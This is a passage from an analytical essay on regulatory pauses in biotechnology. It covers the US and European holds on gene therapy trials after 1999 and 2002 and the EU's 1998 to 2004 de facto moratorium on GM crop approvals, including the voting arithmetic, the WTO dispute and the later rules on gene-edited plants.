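At that meeting the panel voted 19 to 1 to let trials in blood stem cells go ahead for patients who had no acceptable alternative, according to Tufts Journal's *Gene therapy*. For X-linked SCID it unanimously advised a further hold of 18 months to two years, except for children whose transplant had failed or who would otherwise die. California Healthline's *FDA Panel Recommends ‘Severely Restricted’ Participation in Gene Therapy Trials* reported looser terms for a trial in a related immune disorder.

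The FDA eased the wider hold in April 2003, according to *DNA as Therapeutics; an Update*. The blanket hold therefore lasted about three months for most of the 27 trials, although each investigator still had to satisfy the agency about their own study. The SCID trials, however, had been on hold since 2002, and the FDA suspended three of them again after a third French child developed leukaemia. California Healthline's *FDA Advisory Committee Recommends Resumption of One of Three Suspended Gene Therapy* reported that in March 2005 the agency's advisers again recommended limiting two of the three to patients without reasonable alternatives.

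The NIH's advice had meanwhile halted research that the FDA's order did not cover. The FDA's order applied only to trials in stem cells, but an NIH letter to researchers, also dated 14 January 2003, urged them to stop enrolling patients in any trial that used retroviruses in blood cells or their precursors. Steven Rosenberg of the National Cancer Institute told the NIH's advisory committee that ethics boards often treat its advice as binding, and that his own board had put off considering a trial in mature immune cells because of the letter. Carl June of the University of Pennsylvania had voluntarily stopped an HIV trial, although patients with similar cells had gone hundreds of patient-years without a case of leukaemia. The committee voted 9 to 1 to leave trials for other diseases out of its new recommendations.

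Regulators elsewhere had much the same evidence and reached quite different decisions:

- Germany recommended a hold on all trials using retrovirally altered cells in September 2002, after the first case and a leukaemia in mice. In February 2003 it began clearing trials one at a time.
- Britain let Great Ormond Street Hospital in London keep enrolling boys with X-linked SCID. Its advisers decided that withdrawing approval would be unethical, according to Progress Educational Trust's *UK gene therapy report published*.
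- Italy considered each trial separately.
- Japan kept its SCID trials on hold and let other gene therapy trials proceed.

Part of the disagreement was about the alternative to gene therapy. American advisers wanted children with X-linked SCID to try a bone marrow transplant from a half-matched relative first. European doctors were more sceptical of such transplants, and the British working party preferred to judge each case separately. The British decision carried a risk, as the later leukaemia in London showed, but most of the boys treated there and in Paris benefited.

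### What the slump cost and what it bought

The harm to patients is hard to estimate because most of these trials could not have helped many of the people in them. By 2004, 84 per cent of gene therapy trials were in Phase I or the combined Phase I/II. Richard Junghans, a cancer researcher at Harvard, reminded the NIH committee that volunteers in Phase I trials should expect to help future patients but probably not themselves. A hold would therefore mostly harm people who needed the finished treatment years later.

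Some volunteers did have more immediate reasons to object. Rosenberg was treating people with advanced melanoma whose median survival was under a year, and some patients in one of his trials had responded. People this ill had more to fear from even a three-month delay than from a cancer that might appear in three years. The trade-off was different for a baby with SCID, who might live for decades and could often have a transplant. The FDA's blanket order in January treated these groups alike, and its advisers began to distinguish between them six weeks later.

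According to Live Science, scientists successfully used gene therapy for Gelsinger's disease, a liver enzyme shortage, in 2021, 22 years after he died. Researchers first had to find a better way to get the gene into the liver, so fear and regulation don't explain all of that delay.

One of the better carriers came from Wilson's own laboratory. Adeno-associated virus (AAV) is a small virus that, despite its name, is not an adenovirus. With a grant from the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, Wilson's team identified 120 new AAVs and sent them to 700 researchers around the world. Only 19 of the 918 trials in the 2004 count used AAV, but about one in ten of the roughly 1,400 trials added to the database between then and the end of 2015 did.

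Researchers also redesigned retroviral vectors to make them less likely to switch on cancer genes. *20 Years of Legislation*, a review of Australian regulation, dates these safer vectors to 2007 onward and describes later successes in treating haemophilia, sickle cell disease, inherited blindness and some blood cancers.

It is not clear that the slump contributed to any of this. Scientists learned what to fix from the accidents, and Fischer's team helped by sharing its data quickly and storing samples that could be analysed later. A hold gives researchers a reason to find the cause, but they could have redesigned the vectors while low-risk trials continued. Researchers also kept using adenoviruses, the kind of virus that killed Gelsinger, and the number of adenovirus trials in the database grew from 240 to 517 by 2015.

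Better safety reporting is easier to trace to the events of 1999. Before Gelsinger's death, most reports of serious adverse events in adenovirus trials never reached the NIH. At its June 2003 meeting, the NIH committee reviewed 111 reports of adverse events, 12 of them serious, unexpected and possibly due to the treatment. One report, from a haemophilia trial, described a volunteer whose liver enzymes rose to nine times the normal level after an infusion of AAV into the liver. The investigators suspected an immune reaction that their animal studies had not predicted. By then, several American teams had also rewritten their consent forms to describe the French leukaemias.

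The FDA also planned a system for following gene therapy patients over time. Its *Gene Therapy Patient Tracking System* explained that the agency's safety records were mostly organised by product, while different companies' gene therapies often shared very similar vectors. A danger in one might therefore apply to many others.

### Later deaths

Later deaths have generally brought narrower responses, though the evidence covers only a few cases. Around 2016, three patients died in a Phase II trial of a Juno Therapeutics treatment that genetically alters patients' own immune cells to attack cancer. Scrip reported that development of the treatment stopped only briefly, while the industry's pipeline kept growing quickly.

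Two deaths in Chinese trials became public in 2026. A six-year-old girl had died in 2025 after doctors delivered a gene-editing treatment to her brain, and a boy with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a progressive muscle-wasting disease, had died in a trial run by the company HuidaGene. According to Gizmodo's *After 2 Deaths and Reports of Brain Tumors*, both trials used a Chinese pathway that lets doctors and hospitals run early studies with less government oversight. HuidaGene stopped its trial after the boy's death, and the Chinese government has signalled that it will tighten the pathway's rules. Matthew Porteus, a Stanford gene therapy researcher, told Gizmodo that American safeguards would probably have prevented the girl's death but might not have prevented the boy's.

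The public learned of Gelsinger's death 12 days after it happened. The girl's death in China became public only in late July 2026, when *Science* magazine reported it, and Porteus complained that scientists still knew too little about either case to learn from it.

Gene therapy has also changed since 1999. When Gelsinger died, a hold could only stop experiments. Doctors have now treated thousands of people with AAV, and for some fatal childhood diseases gene therapy is the only option, so stopping the whole field would obviously harm identifiable patients. Britain's advisers reasoned this way in 2003 about the only gene therapy that clearly worked at the time.

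The risks have changed too. In May 2026, researchers at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia reported a brain tumour in a boy who had received gene therapy four years earlier, probably caused by the viral vector. Surgeons removed it. Because the tumour took four years to appear, a hold could have prevented it only if regulators had stopped treatment on suspicion alone.

Several of the specialists Gizmodo interviewed worried about delay as well as danger. Joy Xiang of the University of California, Riverside, said some patients had died waiting for a therapy. She wanted faster and better-funded outside review for urgent cases, without looser rules. In June 2026, a few weeks before the girl's death became public, some American lawmakers were pushing for a different remedy, copying parts of the Chinese pathway.

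## How did Europe stop approving GM crops without a GM accident?

Every gene therapy hold described so far followed harm to a patient or a fault in a trial. Europe stopped approving GM crops after the public mood changed, and most of the events behind that change were unrelated to GM crops.

*Why are most Europeans opposed to GMOs?* (Bonny, 2003) describes a French debate that stayed within a fairly small circle until late 1996, although parliament had discussed the subject in 1992. Less than three years later, by the end of June 1999, twelve of the fifteen EU governments had signed statements promising either to have approvals suspended or to treat applications with great caution.

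### Six events and what they showed about GM crops

On 20 March 1996 the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or "mad cow disease". Officials had told the public for years that British beef was safe. According to the Pew Initiative, early estimates put the eventual British death toll as high as 100,000, though by 2005 it was 149. Cows had caught BSE from feed containing infected animal remains, so genetic modification played no part. But British officials and scientists were soon assuring the public in much the same terms that GM food was safe.

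American GM crops, mainly soybeans and maize, began to arrive late that year. American traders had mixed them with the ordinary harvest. The shipments provided no new information about safety. Gaskell (2000), in *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union*, argues that the public's crucial concern was the lack of labels, which left shoppers with no choice. The EU did not pass labelling rules for these soybeans and maize until September 1997.

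In February 1997 scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Cloning an animal is a different technique from adding a gene to a plant, so cloning Dolly provided no evidence about GM crops. Gaskell describes how coverage moved from triumph to "Hitler's dream" within a day, and to eugenics and designer babies within three days.

In August 1998 the biochemist Árpád Pusztai said on British television that rats fed GM potatoes had grown poorly and had weakened immune systems. The potatoes carried a gene for an insect-killing protein from snowdrops. His employer, the Rowett Research Institute in Aberdeen, suspended him. The Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, reviewed the work in 1999 and judged it too flawed to support any conclusion. Even if the results had been sound, the experiment concerned one type of GM potato, which no company was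 selling.

In May 1999 John Losey and two colleagues at Cornell University reported in *Nature* that pollen from insect-resistant maize could kill monarch butterfly caterpillars. They dusted the pollen onto milkweed leaves in a laboratory, and 44 per cent of the caterpillars that ate the leaves died within four days. None died on leaves with ordinary pollen or no pollen. The experiment was evidence of a possible hazard to wildlife, but it did not show how much pollen caterpillars eat in the wild. Field studies published in 2001 found the risk negligible for most varieties, though pollen from an early Novartis maize was more toxic.

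A few days after the butterfly paper was published, Belgians learned that dioxin, a toxic pollutant, had got into chickens and eggs through animal feed. This scandal had nothing to do with GM crops either. Shops in several countries cleared Belgian products from their shelves, and the Belgian government lost an election in mid-June.

Only Pusztai and the Cornell team presented evidence about the effects of GM plants, and it came from laboratory work. The other events mattered because they reduced trust. Bonny adds two older French scandals, over HIV-contaminated blood and asbestos, and argues that they led people to think firms and officials sometimes ignore health risks to protect their own interests.

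### What the opinion surveys measured

The best figures come from Eurobarometer, the European Commission's regular opinion survey, which polled about 16,000 people across the EU in 1999. They show a large fall in support for GM food but leave out about half the people interviewed.

Interviewers described GM food as "using modern biotechnology in the production of foods", for example to raise the protein content, make food keep longer or change its taste. They then asked whether this was useful, risky and morally acceptable, and whether it should be encouraged. Gaskell counted people as supporters if they found it useful and morally acceptable and wanted it encouraged, whether or not they thought it risky. He counted them as opponents if they thought it risky and answered no to the other three questions. He left out everyone else, including people who skipped a question, and called the supporters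 and opponents together the "decided public".

| Support for GM food (% of the decided public) | 1996 | 1999 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 67 | 47 | 63 |
| France | 54 | 35 | 30 |
| Greece | 49 | 19 | 24 |

Gaskell's table implies only 14 per cent for Greece in 1999, but his Greek figures add up to 95 per cent instead of 100, so the later Eurobarometer figure is probably right.

Across the EU, opponents of GM food rose from 39 to 53 per cent of people who had taken a side, which is the source of the common statement that a majority of Europeans had turned against it. Among everyone interviewed, opponents rose only from 20 to 24 per cent, while supporters fell from 32 to 21 per cent. The main change was the fall in support, and many former supporters seem to have ended up unsure or with mixed views.

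Opposition was much higher on other questions. In 2001, 71 per cent of Europeans agreed with "I do not want this kind of food", and 56 per cent thought GM food was dangerous, according to Bonny. These figures and Gaskell's cannot form a single trend, because agreeing with one blunt sentence is easier than giving four consistent answers.

The timing of the surveys also limits what they can show. The 1996 survey took place in the autumn, months after the British admission about BSE, and the 1999 survey late in the year, after the ministers' June statements. The decline between them therefore leaves out the immediate shock of BSE, and governments' own public doubts may have caused some of the decline.

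Since 1991, Eurobarometer surveys had asked whether biotechnology would improve life over the next 20 years. Analysts combined the answers into an index that is positive when optimists outnumber pessimists. Between 1993 and 1996 the British score fell from 47 to 26, as one would expect if BSE had reduced optimism there. The French score barely changed over those years, from 45 to 46, but fell to 25 by 1999. The Greek score had already fallen from 70 to 47 by 1993, before any of the six events.

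### Campaigners and supermarkets

Environmental groups had opposed genetic engineering since the 1980s without reaching many people. Bonny found that the opposition in France began with Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth, Green politicians and organic farming associations. It then spread to a small farmers' union, the Confédération Paysanne, and to groups opposed to globalisation. The opponents sent out petitions and standard letters to politicians, filed lawsuits, and were early users of mailing lists and websites. Some of their claims were partial or biased but looked well established because they were repeated online.

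The campaign also benefited the groups running it. Bonny credits work on GM crops with helping to rescue Greenpeace's French branch from serious financial trouble. This helps explain why the groups put so much effort into opposing GM crops, which had not yet hurt anyone, though it does not make Greenpeace's arguments wrong.

Supermarkets acted before most governments. In 1998 Iceland, a small British frozen-food chain whose chief executive belonged to Greenpeace, said it would remove GM ingredients from its own products. Larger chains followed, mostly by the spring of 1999. Gaskell thinks they acted more to protect their competitive position than out of concern about safety. But shoppers took the withdrawals as proof that GM food was dangerous, and one told his researchers, "We've been eating these unsafe things for years and nobody told us."

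A supermarket could do this without a vote or a scientific opinion. Its decision also covered products the EU had already approved, which the official moratorium largely did not affect. The main gap was animal feed, because shops kept selling meat and milk from animals fed GM soya.

### The national bans

In February 1997 Austria banned Bt176, an insect-resistant maize from Novartis that the EU had just approved. Luxembourg banned it too. France banned two types of oilseed rape in 1998 and Greece banned one. Austria banned two more maize varieties in 1999, and Germany and Italy followed with maize bans in 2000. Austria accounted for three of the nine uses of the safeguard clause, according to a Commission memo that SeedQuest republished.

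The scientific case for these bans was weak. Reuters (1999) reported in October that the EU's plant scientists had rejected Austria's evidence that Monsanto's maize damaged the environment. But the Commission needed the governments' support to overturn a ban, and the voting system made that support hard to get.

The fifteen member states together had 87 votes. Germany, France, Italy and the United Kingdom had 10 each, Spain had 8, and the others had fewer, down to 2 for Luxembourg. A proposal needed 62 votes to pass, so governments with 26 could block it, and an abstention had the same effect as a vote against.

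The Commission found this out when it asked the committee of national representatives to lift the Austrian and Luxembourg maize bans. BioCentury's *Repeal repelled* reported that Austria, Luxembourg and Greece opposed the plan, while Belgium, Denmark, France and Ireland abstained. The three opponents had 11 votes, too few to block the plan alone, but the abstainers had another 21. That left at most 55 in favour, and the bans stayed. The Commission could have taken the governments to court but, according to the Pew Initiative, chose not to at the time.

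### The June 1999 declarations

Environment ministers met in Luxembourg on 24 and 25 June 1999 to revise Directive 90/220, the law under which the EU approved GM crops. According to edie's *EU environment ministers freeze GMO authorisations*, they agreed to limit approvals to ten years, improve labelling and require companies to be able to trace each GMO. France, Ireland and Italy abstained. Together they had 23 votes, three short of a blocking minority, so the agreement passed.

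Two groups of governments then added their own statements. *Erklæringer om grundbetingelser for GMO-håndtering* (1999), in the Danish parliament's files, contains the full text of both. Denmark, Greece, France, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would act to have all new approvals for growing GM crops or selling GM products suspended until the EU adopted rules on labelling and tracing GM products.

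Austria, Belgium, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden signed a milder text. They promised a "thoroughly precautionary approach" and said they would approve nothing until it was demonstrated to do no harm to health or the environment. Read literally, this condition was stricter than waiting for a labelling law, because ministers could agree on a law but no study can prove the complete absence of harm. Only Britain, Ireland and Portugal signed neither text.

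The five governments in the first group had 30 votes, enough to block any approval on their own. If France or Italy had left, the other four would have had only 20, too few to block. Belgium and Austria joined later and raised the total to 39, so the group could then have lost any one large country and still blocked approvals. Reuters' *Chronology of EU's ban on gene crops and foods* (2004) dates the blocking minority to their arrival, but by the count of votes it already existed.

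The ministers knew they had no legal basis for a moratorium. European Voice (1999) reported that they had stopped short of the formal moratorium France and Greece wanted, but that officials expected approvals to stop in practice, probably until 2002. According to Down To Earth's *Moratorium on GMOS* (1999), the German environment minister, Jürgen Trittin, told reporters that it would be a de facto moratorium, though "legally-speaking we cannot call it that".

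Some of the governments that had called for a halt were still sponsoring applications for EU approval of GM products. CORDIS's *Commissioner calls for explanation of GMO hypocrisy* describes how Ritt Bjerregaard, the environment commissioner, wrote to ask them whether they meant to withdraw the applications.

### Why the Commission did not approve the crops anyway

A blocking minority should only have caused a delay, because the Commission made the final decision after a deadlock. But that helped the applicant only if the Commission kept processing the application.

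Europe stopped approving GM crops before the June declarations. Spain had submitted Monsanto's GM cotton in 1996, and the EU's scientists had reviewed it favourably. According to BioWorld, the Commission supported it too, but in February 1999 the governments let the deadline for a committee vote pass. The Commission should then have sent the application to the Council but did not. *GM moratorium set for six months* (Farmers Weekly, 2000) reported that in March 2000 the Commission held back another three applications, saying that the companies needed more time to clarify them.

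The Commission said it opposed a general suspension, but it never fully explained in public why it went along with one. It probably had several reasons.

In January 1997 the Commission had used its tie-breaking power to approve the Novartis maize although most governments opposed it, and Austria banned the crop within weeks. Matulionyte writes in *Transatlantic GMO Dispute in the WTO* that approving the first GM products against public opposition discredited the whole system. Another forced approval would probably have led to more bans, which the Commission could not easily remove.

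An approval could also have no effect, because the country that had first received the application still had to consent in writing. In some cases the national authority withheld its consent (Wüger 2006, *Biotech Products WTO Panel Report*). France did this with two types of oilseed rape.

The Commission was also politically weak. All its members had resigned in March 1999 after a report on fraud and mismanagement, and Bjerregaard was only an acting commissioner when the ministers met. On 28 June, three days after that meeting, the Council adopted new general rules for committee votes, and the Commission promised to avoid going against a predominant view in the Council in especially sensitive fields. The promise was general, but GM crops were an obvious example. The Commission also needed these same governments' votes to pass the revised directive, which it saw as the proper way to restart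 approvals.

A Commission spokeswoman later conceded that the moratorium had no legal basis and called it "a political problem", according to the Canadian government's chronology, *Canada Initiates WTO Proceedings against the European Union on GMOs*. The WTO panel attributed the freeze to the five governments, the Commission or both. The sequence of events suggests that both were responsible, because the governments could block a vote but only the Commission could stop the procedure from reaching its last step.

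### Which explanation fits best

Distrust left over from the food scandals, which writers usually blame, probably made people readier to listen to campaigners without determining which governments would act. In 2002 only 14 per cent of Europeans trusted national authorities to tell the truth about biotechnology, while 46 per cent trusted environmental organisations, according to the Pew Initiative. But this distrust doesn't explain the differences between countries. Britain had by far the worst BSE epidemic, yet in 1999 it had more support for GM food than France, Greece, Denmark or Austria, and it signed neither declaration. Austria had found no BSE in its own cattle, yet only 31 per cent of Austrians who had made up their minds supported GM food in 1996.

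The lack of benefit to consumers explains why opposition was high better than it explains why opposition grew. Weedkiller-tolerant soybeans help farmers and seed companies, and shoppers noticed no difference in price or taste. Gaskell found that Europeans accepted some risk from biotechnology when they saw a use for it, as with GM bacteria that make medicines, and he called usefulness the "Achilles heel" of the first GM foods. But the soybeans were no more useful to shoppers in 1996, when 61 per cent of people who had made up their minds supported GM food. The survey question described foods that last longer or contain more protein, so opposition to the products on sale may have been stronger than the survey measured.

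Protecting European farmers seems to have been at most a minor motive for the freeze, though American officials suspected protectionism. The freeze hurt American maize exporters, but soybeans were a far bigger trade, worth $1.5 billion in 1998, and the EU kept importing the GM variety it had approved. European seed companies could not get approvals either. Spain, one of the two largest European buyers of American maize before the dispute, grew GM maize and sponsored Monsanto's cotton. The Confédération Paysanne wanted less industrial farming, a different aim from keeping out American grain.

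Organised campaigning fits the timing and the geography better. Gaskell links the collapse of support in Greece, the steepest of the three, to an intensive national campaign that included supermarket boycotts. But the effect of a campaign is usually hard to isolate, because groups campaign hardest where they expect the public to be receptive.

Green parties mattered because two of their members, Dominique Voynet of France and Edo Ronchi of Italy, were environment ministers in June 1999, and their countries supplied 20 of the 30 votes behind the suspension. But Germany and Finland also had Green environment ministers and signed the milder text, while Denmark, Greece and Luxembourg signed the stronger one without a Green environment minister. Voynet had also been in office in November 1997, when her government allowed farmers to grow the Novartis maize. By June 1999 the public was hostile to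 GM crops and the Commission had stopped forcing approvals through, so the same government had very little to lose by refusing new ones.

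## Why did the European freeze last until 2004, and what came after it?

The freeze on GM crops lasted until 2004 mainly because five governments had made its end conditional on a law that nobody had drafted yet. The EU took almost five years to write that law, pass it and bring it into effect. The WTO case that the United States, Canada and Argentina started in May 2003 probably changed the end date very little. When approvals restarted, European farmers gained almost no new GM crops to grow, and the rules that ended the freeze later held back gene-edited plants.

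### Waiting for the labelling law

In their June 1999 statement, recorded in *Erklæringer om grundbetingelser for GMO-håndtering*, Denmark, Greece, France, Italy and Luxembourg urged the Commission to submit full draft rules on labelling and tracing without delay. Only the Commission could propose these rules, so the length of the freeze depended partly on how fast it worked.

The seven governments that signed the milder statement asked the Commission to deal with labelling through the committee procedure in the existing directive, which would have been quicker and avoided a new law. The Commission eventually proposed full legislation, which had to pass both the ministers and the European Parliament.

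| Step | Period | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| The Commission prepares the labelling and tracing laws | June 1999 to 2001 | about 2 years |
| Ministers and Parliament pass them | 2001 to July 2003 | about 2 years |
| Companies and authorities prepare for them | July 2003 to April 2004 | 9 months |
| The Commission approves a new product | April to May 2004 | 1 month |

During the two years it spent preparing that proposal, the Commission was also trying to finish a different law. It had proposed changes to Directive 90/220, the approval law, about a year and a half before the June 1999 meeting, according to CORDIS. Ministers agreed on their version at that meeting, but the European Parliament still had to give it a second reading, and the two sides settled the text only in December 2000. The resulting law, Directive 2001/18, widened the risk assessment to cover indirect and delayed effects,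 as Meacher told the British Parliament (Hansard, 1999). EU directives take effect through national laws, and governments had until October 2002 to write this one into theirs.

The Commission seems to have hoped that the new directive would be enough to restart approvals. In 2000 it offered the governments extra safeguards in return. Environment ministers meeting in Paris welcomed the safeguards but refused to let approvals resume, BioWorld reported, and the five governments now also wanted rules on liability for environmental damage. Margot Wallström, the environment commissioner, had expected the freeze to end that year. In December she conceded that governments would not consider lifting it until they had received more proposals, according to a news report copied in GMWatch's *EU says GMO "ban" to stay until at least mid-2001*. The labelling and tracing proposals followed in 2001.

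By March 2003 the new directive had been in force for five months, and 19 applications were waiting, ten of them for cultivation. Some governments argued that the directive gave them all the legal basis they needed. Others still refused to approve anything until the labelling and tracing laws had passed, as Times Higher Education (2003) reported. Their demands apparently no longer included liability. The Commission told ministers not to expect any approvals before the autumn.

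The EU adopted two regulations in July 2003, and they applied from 18 April 2004. Regulation 1829/2003 covers the approval and labelling of GM food and feed, and Regulation 1830/2003 covers tracing. According to the Congressional Research Service, they changed the system in several ways:

- Companies must label food made from GM crops even if no modified material is left in it, as with refined soya oil. The old rules had exempted such products.
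- Animal feed needs a label too, but meat, milk and eggs from animals that ate GM feed do not.
- A product that accidentally contains up to 0.9 per cent of an approved GM crop needs no label.
- Firms must keep records of GM products at every stage from farm to consumer.
- A single body, the European Food Safety Authority, carries out the scientific risk assessment.

The labelling and tracing rules mostly provided information, which let shoppers avoid GM food but did not change anyone's view of whether it was safe. In May 2004 David Byrne, the health commissioner, called the issue "a question of consumer choice".

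### The sweetcorn that ended the freeze

The first product approved after the freeze was a sweetcorn called Bt-11, which makes its own insecticide. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 19 May 2004* (2004) shows how long an application could take even when every EU scientific opinion was favourable. Novartis, whose seed business later became part of Syngenta, applied in the Netherlands in February 1999. The Dutch food authority judged the sweetcorn as safe as ordinary maize in May 2000, but other governments then raised objections. The EU's Scientific Committee on Food considered those objections and agreed with the Dutch in April 2002. The Commission did not send a proposal to ministers until February 2004.

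The ministers voted on 26 April 2004, eight days after the new labelling rules came into force. Six countries voted in favour, six voted against and three abstained, according to Times Higher Education's *Commission authorises import of canned GM-sweet corn under new strict labelling conditions* (2004). Under the weighted voting system, the supporters had 35 of the 62 votes they needed. The six opponents had 29, enough to block approval on their own.

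Denmark, Greece, France and Luxembourg voted against approval, even though the EU had now adopted the labelling and tracing rules they had made their condition in 1999. Of the five countries that had set that condition, only Italy changed sides. Portugal, which had signed neither statement in 1999, also voted no. The freeze ended because the Commission was again willing to use its power to approve a product when governments deadlocked, which it did on 19 May.

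The Commission probably found this easier because it could say it had delivered the rules the governments had asked for. It had also started with a fairly safe choice. The decision covered only imports of fresh and canned sweetcorn, and Bt-11 grain had been legal in European feed and processed foods since 1998. Syngenta's application to grow Bt-11 in Europe was still pending.

But a week later Syngenta announced that it would not sell the sweetcorn in Europe for the time being, because food companies did not want it. Its director general, André Goig, said the approval had no financial effect on the firm, according to Times Higher Education's *Syngenta decides not to market GM product in the EU after all* (2004). The head of Europe's biotechnology trade association called the approval "a step forward, but not really a very big one", according to Scott's *Euro GM moratorium ends*.

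### The case at the World Trade Organization

The three countries that brought the case all exported GM crops. They relied mainly on the WTO's Agreement on Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures, which covers rules meant to protect human, animal and plant health. It lets governments set their own level of protection but requires them to base their rules on science and complete approval procedures "without undue delay".

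The EU argued that there was no moratorium, only individual applications that had taken time for good reasons. It filed its first full defence on 17 May 2004, two days before the Commission approved the sweetcorn. The panel issued its report in September 2006, about 18 months later than first planned.

The panel found that a moratorium had existed and had caused undue delay in 24 of the 27 applications the complainants listed. But it treated the moratorium as a decision about timing, not a health measure in its own right, according to InforMEA. The complainants therefore lost their argument that the EU should have had a risk assessment to justify it.

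The panel was stricter about the national bans on crops that the EU had already approved. Governments may restrict a product provisionally when the science is insufficient, but the EU's own committees had studied these crops and found no reason to ban them. The panel concluded that there was enough evidence for a proper risk assessment and that none of the six countries had based its ban on one.

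The panel did not rule on whether GM crops were safe. *From 800 pages to 1* (2006), a summary of the interim ruling, lists the safety of GM products among the questions the panel said it had not examined, along with whether GM and ordinary crops are alike and whether the EU may require approval before sale. In its report, the panel also declined to decide whether the precautionary principle, which the EU had invoked, was a general rule of international law.

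Howse and Horn think the panel should have taken scientific disagreement more seriously, since some of the national bans rested partly on a careful second look at the EU's assessments. They also admit that the EU was in an awkward position, because to win on this point its trade lawyers would have had to persuade the panel that the Commission's own safety experts were wrong.

The ruling had little practical effect. The Commission called it obsolete because the EU had decided on ten applications since the case began and was reviewing more than 30, according to CORDIS's *WTO reiterates ruling against EU's de-facto GM moratorium*. The panel did not ask the EU to rewrite its approval system. In January 2008 the United States asked for permission to retaliate, but the two sides suspended those proceedings a month later, and USTR still lists the dispute as pending. Canada settled in 2009 and Argentina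 in 2010, in return for regular talks.

The dates don't support a large effect from the WTO case, though it could have hastened the end of the freeze before any ruling. The Commission had proposed the labelling laws two years before the complaint. In March 2003, two months before the complaint, it already hoped to restart approvals that autumn, but they didn't restart until May 2004. The Independent reported that British officials had warned in 1999 of a WTO case, and the other governments went ahead with the freeze anyway. Even the US Trade Representative's office, which had reason to claim credit, wrote in 2006 only that the new approvals were "perhaps in response to" its case.

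The case may have mattered more to the Commission than to the governments. While the panel was sitting, the Commission had a good reason to use its tie-breaking power, because doing so would show that its system could produce approvals. Without that pressure, it might have waited until a majority of governments supported approval.

### Approvals without planting

After 2004 the EU approved GM products for import much more readily than for planting. By 2010 it had approved several maize varieties for food or feed, but only one new crop for planting, a potato called Amflora meant for industrial starch. The EU had approved MON810, an insect-resistant maize from Monsanto, for planting in 1998, just before the freeze.

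The national bans also survived. The Commission asked environment ministers to lift the bans on approved GM products, but the ministers kept them at their meeting in Luxembourg on 24 June 2005, according to the Luxembourg Presidency of the Council of the European Union's *Environment Council* (2005). Several governments were still blocking approved products in 2010, even after the 2006 WTO ruling.

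In 2015 the EU made such bans much easier to defend. Directive 2015/412 lets a member state forbid growing an approved GM crop on its territory for reasons such as farm policy or land use, without evidence of a risk to health or the environment. More than half of the member states used it within the year. The Commission had hoped that governments free to ban a crop at home would stop blocking its approval for the whole EU. By then MON810 was the only GM crop that European farmers grew commercially, mostly in Spain.

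### Gene-edited plants

The rules also came to cover gene editing, which barely existed when the EU wrote them. Tools such as CRISPR let scientists cut DNA at a chosen point and make a small change there, often without adding a foreign gene. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that plants made with these methods fall under the GMO laws. A breeder who changed one gene on purpose therefore needed full approval, while plants with thousands of random mutations caused by radiation stayed exempt.

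The 1999 governments had wanted tracing rules so that approvals could begin again, but 20 years later those rules were preventing approvals of gene-edited plants. Applicants had to supply a laboratory test that identifies their GM plant, which is straightforward when the plant contains a gene from another species. A small edit, however, can look exactly like a natural mutation. In Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026), Alexandra Molitorisová and Aleksandra Hubar-Kołodziejczyk argue that this made it impossible in practice to get a gene-edited plant approved.

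Changing the law on gene-edited plants took longer than the original moratorium. Ministers asked the Commission for a study in November 2019, the Commission published it in April 2021, and it proposed a new law in July 2023. Patents were the most contentious issue. Parliament at first wanted to ban patents on edited plants, and ministers were deadlocked until Denmark, which was chairing their meetings, brokered a deal that allowed them.

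The EU adopted Regulation (EU) 2026/1388 on 17 June 2026. According to the European Commission, it entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028. Until then, edited plants remain under the existing GMO rules. The Commission must also write the detailed procedures the law needs to work, and it was still gathering evidence for them in September 2026.

The regulation divides edited plants into two categories:

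- **Category 1** covers plants with small changes that breeders could have produced conventionally. Molitorisová and Hubar-Kołodziejczyk give the limit as 20 base pairs, the paired "letters" of DNA, although some larger changes that use the crop's own gene pool also qualify. After a check that they belong in this category, these plants are exempt from the GMO rules.
- **Category 2** covers all other edited plants. They still need GMO approval, with some lighter requirements.

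A plant that resists weedkillers or makes a known insecticide cannot be in Category 1, however small the edit. These were the two main traits of the GM crops that Europe argued over in the 1990s. Seeds of Category 1 plants will need a label but the food made from them will not, so for these plants the EU has given up most of the labelling that governments spent five years waiting for.

Restrictions on organic farming remain, and there is no similar route for edited animals or microorganisms (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, 2026). The limit on the number of genetic changes may also prove too tight to make the new category worthwhile for investors.

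### What the freeze cost

The best-documented loss was roughly $1.5 billion in American maize exports to the EU over five and a half years. The growers' net loss was smaller, because they could sell much of the grain elsewhere, perhaps at a lower price. Industry groups put the loss at $300 million a year, almost the whole value of the trade.

Trade problems continued after the freeze ended. From 2007 the EU turned away American corn gluten, an animal feed, if it contained any trace of a variety the EU had not approved. European feed companies complained in 2010 of shortages and high prices. The labelling rules also required exporters who wanted to sell unlabelled food to keep GM and ordinary crops apart from the field onward. Many American food manufacturers chose not to sell GM products in Europe.

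According to UNCTAD, the United States also told the WTO panel that the freeze had encouraged some developing countries to restrict GM imports and research. If this is true, the harm could be larger than the lost maize trade, because farmers in poor countries may have missed out on useful crops. But this was one side's argument in a legal dispute, and governments in those countries had their own concerns, including access to European markets.

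Lost research is harder to measure. Paarlberg (2021), in *Europe Is Sinking Biotech—Again*, argues that European caution has slowed progress in crop biotechnology for more than two decades. It seems very likely that companies developed fewer crops for a market where they could not get approval. But the official freeze explains only part of this loss. Supermarkets had begun removing GM ingredients before most governments acted, and Syngenta's sweetcorn went unsold after it was approved. European demand for GM food would probably have been weak even without a moratorium.

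The largest estimate of forgone gains concerns gene editing, not the 1998–2004 freeze. *Foregone Benefits of Gene Editing in the European Union*, by the Breakthrough Institute and the Alliance for Science, estimates that the EU would lose €171 billion to €335 billion a year by not adopting the new techniques. Both groups campaign for wider use of biotechnology. Their range equals about 1 to 2.5 per cent of the EU's economy in 2020, and its lower end is more than 500 times the yearly loss in American maize exports.

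The estimate is best read as an upper bound. Besides farming, it covers medicine, materials, chemicals and energy, most of which do not depend on the rules for plants. It also assumes that the techniques will deliver what their supporters expect and that Europe would gain none of it under the existing law. The estimate therefore does not show that Europe's GM rules cost that much.

### Whether anyone was safer

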